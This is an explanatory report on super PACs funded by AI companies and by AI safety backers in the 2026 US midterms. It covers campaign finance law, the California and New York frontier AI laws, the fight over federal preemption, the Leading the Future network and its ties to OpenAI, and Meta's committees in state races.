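# AI Industry and AI Safety Super PACs in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

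## What super PACs are, and why AI companies began to use them

In 2025 and 2026 people and companies with a stake in artificial intelligence committed more than $100 million to American elections to influence how governments regulate it. They mainly targeted the 2026 party primaries, which picked the candidates, and the midterm elections of 3 November, when voters filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Two networks of political committees stood out in the races for Congress. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter rules and a single national standard. Public First, whose nonprofit arm takes money from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, backs candidates who want stricter rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks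 spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone.

### Super PACs and the ban on coordination

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give money to a candidate or a party. Its formal name is "independent-expenditure-only committee" (Congressional Research Service, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*). It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may contribute. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. By contrast, an individual could give a candidate's own campaign at most $3,500 per election in 2025–26, and a company could give it nothing.

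Many super PACs work alongside a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. These nonprofits can do some political work without publicly naming their donors, as White explains in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026). A lead super PAC, its sister committees for each party and its nonprofit together form a network.

Super PACs make independent expenditures, mostly on advertising. Under federal law, an independent expenditure expressly urges voters to elect or defeat a clearly identified candidate. The group paying for it must not cooperate with the candidate, a political party or their agents, or act at their request or suggestion.

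If a super PAC and a campaign do work together on an advertisement, it becomes an in-kind contribution and counts against the ordinary limits. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* says an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test: who paid for it, what it contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. The third part does not require a formal agreement. An advertisement meets it if the candidate asked for the advertisement, helped choose its audience or timing, or discussed campaign plans with the payer in a way that mattered to its making. It can also meet the third part if a consultant or former employee carries inside information from one side to the other within 120 days.

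The test has a large exception for publicly available information. A campaign may post its preferred message, or its best material against an opponent, on a public web page, and a super PAC may use that material in an advertisement. A direct request from the candidate still breaks the rule. "Independent" therefore means that the two sides did not confer, though each may know quite well what the other wants.

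### Citizens United and SpeechNow

Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in early 2010. The first, *Citizens United v. FEC*, concerned a film about Hillary Clinton that the nonprofit corporation Citizens United released in January 2008, while she was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. The group wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free on demand in the 30 days before primaries. Federal law then barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcasts about a candidate that close to a vote, or for any speech expressly urging a candidate's election or defeat. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down both bans. According to the FEC's (2010) summary, the Court held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", so the government's interest in preventing corruption could not justify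 banning them. The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld disclosure requirements. Five of the nine justices joined the part of the ruling on spending, and eight joined the part on disclosure, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

That ruling let a company spend its own money but did not decide whether many donors could pool unlimited sums in one group. *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* settled that two months later. SpeechNow was a nonprofit association that planned to take money only from individuals and spend it only on independent expenditures. As a registered political committee, it could have accepted no more than $5,000 a year from each donor. On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington found that limit unconstitutional as applied to SpeechNow, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions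 to Independent Expenditure Committees* (2010) reports that the full court was unanimous. The judges reasoned from *Citizens United* that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. They upheld the registration and reporting rules, according to a second case summary by the FEC (2010). The FEC then issued advisory opinions that let such committees take corporate and union money too. PBS's *New political groups face zero spending and donation limits* credits a *National Journal* columnist with coining the name "super PACs".

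### Why the money goes to primaries

Most House districts reliably elect the same party, so that party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election, so each vote an advertisement changes is a larger share of the total. Primary voters often know little about the candidates, who tend to agree on most issues, and they cannot use party labels to choose between them because the candidates all belong to the same party. The winner can usually expect to hold the seat for years.

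A crowded field further reduces the share of the vote a candidate needs to win. Micah Lasher won the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, with 39% of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). White describes an earlier and cheaper race in northern Virginia, where crypto super PACs spent $1 million on the 2025 Democratic primary for a vacant House seat. Their candidate, James Walkinshaw, won the primary and then easily won the safely Democratic district. Walkinshaw had worked for the late incumbent, Gerry Connolly, so the money was not his only advantage. But $1 million is a small expense for a fund of that size, and it would have little effect in a contested Senate race.

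### The state laws at issue

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, and the states have acted first. The laws most relevant here concern "frontier" models, the most capable systems of their time.

The first big fight was over California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, whose full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Models Act (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it was too broad and might stifle innovation.

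Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The technology industry also lobbied, and succeeded in weakening the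 bill, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

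The two laws are now similar. Both cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The final New York law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) found few substantive differences between the laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days, and New York's law lacks whistleblower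 protections. Neither law lets officials keep a model off the market because they judge it unsafe. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A $1 million fine is small for a developer with billions in revenue. The dispute is more about who gets to write the rules and whether each state may add its own.

### Preemption

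Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Congress can use it to set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The AI industry is campaigning for something closer to a ceiling, with one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones. For example, a House draft bill from June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On a plain reading, the draft would have suspended much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

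A president cannot override state laws by executive order. Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump issued in December 2025, raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against states over their AI laws, but it did not repeal any of them. Preemption also does not always mean lighter rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, which neither California nor New York has claimed.

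### The Fairshake model

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how a single business interest might use super PACs to get the federal law it wanted. Its main super PAC network was Fairshake, whose largest donors are the exchange Coinbase, the blockchain company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. The industry spent at least $130 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through Fairshake, according to White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*.

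Fairshake raised a very large fund and publicized it well before most of the voting. Sledge describes the model as a war chest for punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies, or possible allies, in both parties. The network's largest effort was in Ohio, where it spent $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of crypto. Its second largest was in Michigan's Senate race, where it spent more than $10 million to support a Democrat, Elissa Slotkin. Fairshake largely stayed out of Massachusetts, where a pro-crypto Republican was running against Senator Elizabeth Warren. White suspects that the network thought the race was unwinnable and did not want to look weak.

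The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, although politicians, unlike most voters, knew who had paid for them. In Ohio, they promised that Brown's opponent, Bernie Moreno, would bring back manufacturing jobs and stop illegal immigrants from taking taxpayers' money. This makes sense if the aim is to win, since few people choose a senator for his views on crypto. The same reasoning applies to AI, which ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg.

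Moreno won, and in the Senate he has voted for the industry's bills and helped to draft one. It is hard to tell how much Fairshake's spending affected the result. Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points and Brown lost by fewer than four, so Brown ran well ahead of his party and might have lost even without Fairshake's opposition. That uncertainty may not matter much for deterrence, because other legislators could see that a senior senator had crossed the industry, faced $40 million in opposition and lost his seat. The judges in 2010 had considered whether independent spending could buy a promise from a candidate, but a fund like Fairshake can influence legislators without speaking to them or getting a promise from anyone.

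### From crypto to AI

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Some of the people behind it had also worked on Fairshake, and White names two. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to and spokesman for Fairshake, heads Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, a political consultant who sits on Coinbase's board and helped establish Fairshake, is now an OpenAI executive and, by White's account, one of the people behind the AI network. Andreessen Horowitz funds both efforts. By early 2026 it had given about $25 million to crypto committees in that election cycle and another $25 million to Leading the Future. White openly criticizes both industries, but the donations are public record.

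It is less certain why AI companies turned to elections when they did. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that he thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic, which had given tentative support to an amended SB 1047 in 2024 and went on to endorse other California bills. He doubts that any of this would have happened without Anthropic's push for state laws. His account explains the timing fairly well but probably overstates Anthropic's role, since Wiener and Bores were writing bills in any case, and investors who had just watched Fairshake succeed had reason to try the same method. Kovacevich also describes much of the spending as a signal to other politicians. The industry side is signaling that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without consulting the companies will become a target.

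Unlike Fairshake in 2024, Leading the Future faced an opponent with comparable money within months, when Public First set out to support the legislators Leading the Future might otherwise frighten.

### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
- **Late 2025:** Public First launches as a counterweight to Leading the Future.
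- **December 2025:** Trump issues his executive order on state AI laws. About a week later, on the 19th, Hochul signs the first version of the RAISE Act.
- **March 2026:** Texas, North Carolina and Illinois hold the first primaries in which the AI networks spend heavily. Hochul signs the final RAISE Act on the 27th.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, publish the House draft with the three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
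- **23 June 2026:** Bores loses the primary in New York's 12th District to Lasher, after AI groups on both sides spend about $27 million on the race.
- **September 2026:** Details emerge of the Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with control to begin in January. AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, writes Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

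## Leading the Future: donors, structure and aims

Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025, about fourteen months before the midterms. It had formed ten days earlier, with headquarters in Henderson, Nevada, according to the encyclopedia article *Leading the Future*. Two consultants from opposite parties run it. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital strategy and fundraising firm, and worked as a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto, the Fairshake adviser, worked for two New York Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. Their backgrounds suited the group's aim of having allies in both parties.

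### Aims

The founders said in a press release, reprinted in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that they wanted the group to become the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". They promised to oppose policies that in their view "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI or keep AI's benefits from spreading, as well as the people who support such policies. They planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three have since enacted frontier AI laws.

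On its website, Leading the Future described its "ultimate goal" as "the creation of enduring infrastructure and momentum" to keep AI leadership at the centre of American politics (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The release named no bill. Moffatt and Vlasto were blunter with the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). They described a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and called their own side "the counterforce". "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for differing state laws. Explaining why Andreessen Horowitz joined, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it the country's economic strength and security.

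The network made its main demand explicit on 24 November 2025, when its nonprofit, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Nathan Leamer, the nonprofit's executive director, said there was "broad public demand" for "a uniform national approach to AI".

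### The parts of the network

Most of the money enters through the lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, which passes much of it to other groups in the network. Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. This split presumably helps in primaries, where Republican voters might distrust an advertisement from a group that also helps elect Democrats. The network later added American Mission Florida, a committee for state races, and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers.

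Build American AI handles the network's work outside direct electioneering. According to the launch release, the nonprofit side of the network would develop policy, score legislators on their records, organize supporters and answer critics quickly. Build American AI can also run advertisements that judge a named candidate's record on AI. NOTUS explains that if such an advertisement avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit need only report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

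### Pledges, receipts and cash

The network has announced combined fundraising totals, which outsiders cannot fully check because the nonprofit does not disclose its donors. Its super PACs separately report the gifts they receive and their remaining cash to the FEC. The announced totals exceed the reported gifts by tens of millions of dollars.

Leading the Future claimed more than $100 million in commitments at its launch. NOTUS reported its first filings, which covered 2025. Axios covered the first two quarters of 2026 in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) covered the third quarter in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

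| Period ending | Total announced for the whole network | Gifts to the lead super PAC | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million since launch | $39.3 million in the lead super PAC |
| 31 March 2026 | More than $140 million | $25 million in the quarter | About $51 million in the lead super PAC |
| 30 June 2026 | – | – | $31.5 million in the lead super PAC |
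| 30 September 2026 | – | None in the quarter | More than $20 million, affiliates included |

Four people each gave $12.5 million to the lead super PAC in 2025, supplying $50 million of the $50.3 million it received that year. They were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; his wife, Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

The other founding supporters gave far less in publicly disclosed gifts. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, gave $500,000 to Think Big. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission through his firm Lonsdale Enterprises. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, could have given the lead super PAC at most about $300,000 that year, though it may also have given to the nonprofit. Most of the disclosed money came from two venture capitalists and one married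 couple, although the press release had described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators".

The $125 million is harder to account for. The three federal super PACs reported about $51 million in outside gifts for 2025, which leaves about $74 million unexplained. Part of that was probably promises, since the network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and half of it had not arrived. The cash figures also suggest that the network had not received the full amount. It said it held $70 million at the end of 2025, so if it had received $125 million, it must have spent $55 million in a few months. Yet by its own account it had entered only two congressional races, and its one large advertising campaign had a budget of $10 million.

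Promised donations do not explain the whole difference, though. The three super PACs held just under $50 million of the announced $70 million in cash. If that figure is right, other parts of the network held about $20 million. Leading the Future had given Build American AI $5 million, so other donors, whose names are not public, must have supplied most of the rest.

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave all of the $25 million that the lead super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026, bringing their total to $50 million. That quarter, the super PAC gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to the Florida committee. In the second quarter it gave Think Big and American Mission another $10 million each. Its cash fell by almost exactly $20 million, so it probably received little in new donations. It received none in the third quarter.

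Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, who write for the newsletter Transformer and are openly critical of the network. The network was short of willing donors but still had cash, so their judgment that it was "in dire straits" overstates its money troubles. They put its remaining cash at more than $20 million, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept that counted $34 million across the network. The Intercept also reported that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

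Conway was one of the donors Leading the Future had lost. He had already fallen out with Fairshake in 2024 over its spending, as Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* the day after Leading the Future's launch. In October 2026 *Politico* quoted Jay Carney, who works for Conway, as saying that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin think the group repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then offending some of them with partisan choices.

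### How it chooses candidates

Moffatt and Vlasto describe their main test for candidates in much the same words each time. They told Axios in April 2026 that they judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates American jobs and protects users, families and communities. A super PAC is not allowed to plan its advertising with a campaign, so candidates can also learn from public statements like this what the group wants from them.

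Leading the Future supports some candidates who want AI regulation; its test is mainly about which level of government makes the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the network endorsed three Democrats who had all called for AI rules, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Vlasto said that the candidates it supports would work together to pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework". NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That reading is fair for 2025 at least, because the network had just spent months campaigning for a law to override the states, although a national framework could be strict and could leave state laws standing.

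It first applied the test to two candidates, supporting Chris Gober in Texas and opposing Alex Bores in New York. Gober, a Republican and a lawyer for Elon Musk, promised on his campaign website to "protect American innovation from China's economic espionage" and to support investment in AI infrastructure. Bores is the Democratic sponsor of the RAISE Act.

The pattern became less consistent during 2026. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported in June that the network had endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores. Build American AI had also endorsed SB 315, the Illinois frontier AI bill, after the legislature passed it. In the autumn the network spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

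Transformer noticed that Leading the Future changed its positions on state bills shortly after OpenAI made similar changes. Andreessen Horowitz had not made the same shift, and another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. On this account, Leading the Future was trying to satisfy two sets of backers who increasingly disagreed. Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment. A simpler explanation may be just as good. Endorsing a law that has already passed has little downside, and a group that wants friends in the next Congress has reason to support likely winners, whatever bills they have sponsored.

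Some politicians in both parties disliked the attempt to work with both. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was unhappy about the industry's donations to a group that also helped Democrats. In September 2026, more than a hundred Democratic campaign staffers urged their party's leaders to reject its money.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

The Brockmans' $25 million made them the network's largest donors after Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and led many people to associate the network with OpenAI. Brockman told *Wired* that his political giving was about AI policy, not party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* (2026). In September 2025, he and his wife separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Before then, his largest political donation had been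 $5,400 to Hillary Clinton.

OpenAI had a second connection to the network through Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Gizmodo noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported his involvement in early conversations about founding it. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says the founders consulted Lehane when they were setting up the group, but that he is no longer involved.

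In May 2026, OpenAI employees questioned Lehane at a tense meeting and pressed the company to explain its relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. That month, Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. Lehane also began to distance the company from the group, telling one outlet that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

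On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement to staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It added: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It also criticized astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one).

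Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy the company had released it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said employees could now show it to congressional staff.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused the company of "outright lies" and called the super PAC Lehane's brainchild. Transformer had more specific evidence, a 3 May text message in which Leamer told its reporter that four entities funded his work and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

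Both organizations rejected this. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI or been involved with it. The FEC filings support OpenAI on the super PACs, where the large gifts came from the Brockmans and from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but they do not show who funds the nonprofit. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president when he named the company, but he ran the nonprofit and should have known who was paying for it.

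The passage on astroturfing caused further trouble within days, when Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had exposed the accounts.

Around 11 June, ten days after the statement, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He added that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement. In July, a group of OpenAI employees pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC.

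On 30 September, the *New York Times* published the message. Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and had told the newspaper in February that the second half would come by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not arrive in the first or second quarter. The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment. On 2 October, Garrison Lovely published an account in Semafor that drew on internal Slack messages and credited OpenAI employees with the reversal. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

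Staff pressure probably mattered, since Brockman himself mentioned the distraction for people at OpenAI, but it may not be the whole explanation. The second gift was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May, so the Brockmans may already have had doubts or simply been in no hurry. The words "at this time" also left open the possibility of a later gift.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 5 October that the AI industry's political spending was not working (Charles 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). OpenAI's president had helped pay for the effort Altman was criticizing. Altman had little of his own money at stake. Gizmodo reported that his largest political contribution of 2025 was $7,000, to a fund for Senator Mark Warner. He also had a reason to be harsh, because OpenAI was by then calling for stricter federal safety rules and wanted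 less to do with the super PAC. His remark is good evidence of how OpenAI's leadership had come to see the spending, but weaker evidence of its effect on voters or legislators.

### Innovation Council Action

Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4), as an attempt to placate White House allies, who wanted a group that would spend only on Trump's side. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads the group, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed it. It launched at the end of March 2026 with plans to spend more than $100 million supporting candidates who favor deregulation and opposing those who want stricter AI rules, according to Macias (2026) in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Axios reported that it would score legislators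 on their support for Trump's AI agenda. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) mentions the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and people around Elon Musk's company xAI as reported backers.

Almost three months after the $100 million was announced, little of it had become visible. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records in June and found no election spending by the group, no gifts to other political committees and no advertisements on Google or Meta. The nonprofit could have spent money on general advocacy that did not appear in these records, but direct spending on federal candidates would have appeared. The most visible product Transformer found was a YouTube video about American AI companies, which had 15 views. On 29 April an officer of the nonprofit filed to dissolve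 it, then reversed the filing eleven minutes later. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee that had listed the same website. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure remained accurate and had never concerned that committee.

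## Meta's super PACs in state elections

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its political committees with company money and uses them mainly in races for state office. Leading the Future took most of its disclosed money from a venture capital firm and a few wealthy people, and spends mainly on Congress. *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Meta was putting $65 million into state campaigns around the country. That is a very large sum for state politics. The States Project, a left-leaning group that calls itself the top funder in nearly every competitive state legislative chamber, raised a record $100 million for the whole election cycle, according to its *2026 ELECTION RESULTS* (2026).

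The technology industry used to give to politicians mostly through executives' personal donations and corporate PACs, which collect money from employees. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, called the newer approach "a real experiment". Meta still runs a corporate PAC for federal candidates, to whom the company cannot give directly.

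Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) explained that Meta concentrated on the states because busy state legislatures were tech companies' biggest problem. Washington had embraced AI and looked unlikely to pass much technology regulation. By September 2025, 38 states had adopted new AI laws that year, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Quartz (2025).

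### The committees

Meta names four committees on its website and calls them Section 527 organizations, after the part of the tax code that covers political groups. The press calls them super PACs. They do much the same work as federal super PACs, but for state races.

Meta launched its first super PAC for state elections, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (META) California, in August 2025. It backs technology-friendly candidates for state office, according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* (Bellan, 2025). On 23 September, Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, promising it "tens of millions" of dollars to support candidates of both parties in other states. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before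 the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans.

Two more committees began spending in February 2026. The Forge the Future Project supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois. Leading the Future divides its work by party in the same way.

Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) described Forge the Future as backed by a $45 million investment from Meta. But the committee's filing listed only $1.365 million from the company in February, according to Waltens, an editor at the news site Texas Scorecard. The $45 million is therefore probably Meta's budget for all states outside California, which would leave about $20 million of the $65 million for California.

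Meta also funds a fifth committee, California Leads, with Google and other donors. The political operatives who run it include Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Newsom, and it started with more than $10 million from Silicon Valley, according to Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026).

### What Meta says it wants

Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said the company would support state candidates who "embrace AI development" and "champion the U.S. technology industry". According to CIO Dive, Meta cited the more than 1,100 AI-related bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and complained of a growing "patchwork". Baker was more combative, calling for legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

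Meta's concerns extend beyond frontier AI laws. When it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, two California bills were awaiting a decision, according to TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier safety bill, six days later. The other bill, SB 243, dealt with companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. It arguably affected Meta's business more directly, since the company offers chatbots inside apps that many teenagers use.

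Meta also says it wants parents to control how their children use apps and AI. Bellan contrasted that aim with leaked internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's preferred law would require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads anything. Most of that work would fall on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Google is Meta's partner in California Leads, though the two companies evidently don't want all the same laws.

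In Texas, data centers may matter more than either kind of bill. Meta owns data center campuses there and plans a $10 billion one near El Paso. Residents complain about electricity rates, water and land, and leaders of both chambers have put the subject on the agenda for hearings before the 2027 session. Meta has not published a list of what it wants from Texas legislators.

### Texas

Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million on twelve Republicans before the March primary. Nearly 40% of that, about $495,000, was spent on Kelly Hancock, the acting comptroller, who was running for a full term as the state's chief financial officer. The *Houston Chronicle* found that the committee's advertisement for him was about low taxes and better schools and did not mention AI or data centers. Fairshake's advertisements in Ohio had similarly avoided crypto.

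Hancock lost. Don Huffines became the Republican nominee, as Downey noted in a *Texas Tribune* newsletter.

The other eleven candidates were running for the legislature. Forge the Future spent about $194,000 on Trent Ashby, $174,000 on David Cook and $152,000 on Brett Ligon, all candidates for the state Senate. It spent much less on eight members of the state House, from just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez to nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris. Nearly all of the money went through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia, for digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

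Ten of the eleven candidates advanced from the primary to the November election, and the other was waiting for a special election in May. Eight of them were incumbents, who rarely lose primaries, so a few thousand dollars of mail probably did not save any of them, though it may have earned some goodwill. Meta's spending on its three Senate candidates was much larger. A Texas Senate fund that took $500,000 from a trust of Elon Musk's gave two candidates $50,000 each, about a third of what Meta spent on each of its three.

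### Illinois

Meta did much worse in Illinois, although it spent more on each race. Making Our Tomorrow put about $750,000 into four Democratic primaries for the state House, and only one of its candidates won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick won in Chicago's 12th District, while Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and the incumbent Jaime Andrade lost. Miguel Alvelo Rivera won the nomination for Andrade's seat with the support of a left-wing group, according to United Working Families' *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026).

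The three Meta-backed candidates who lost also had support from the sports betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. The companies' committee spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races, about $250,000 each. It won seven and lost only the three in which it and Meta backed the same candidate. Their losses despite support from two industries suggest that they were weak candidates or faced strong opponents. Voters may also have disliked the outside money, but the results alone are not enough to establish that.

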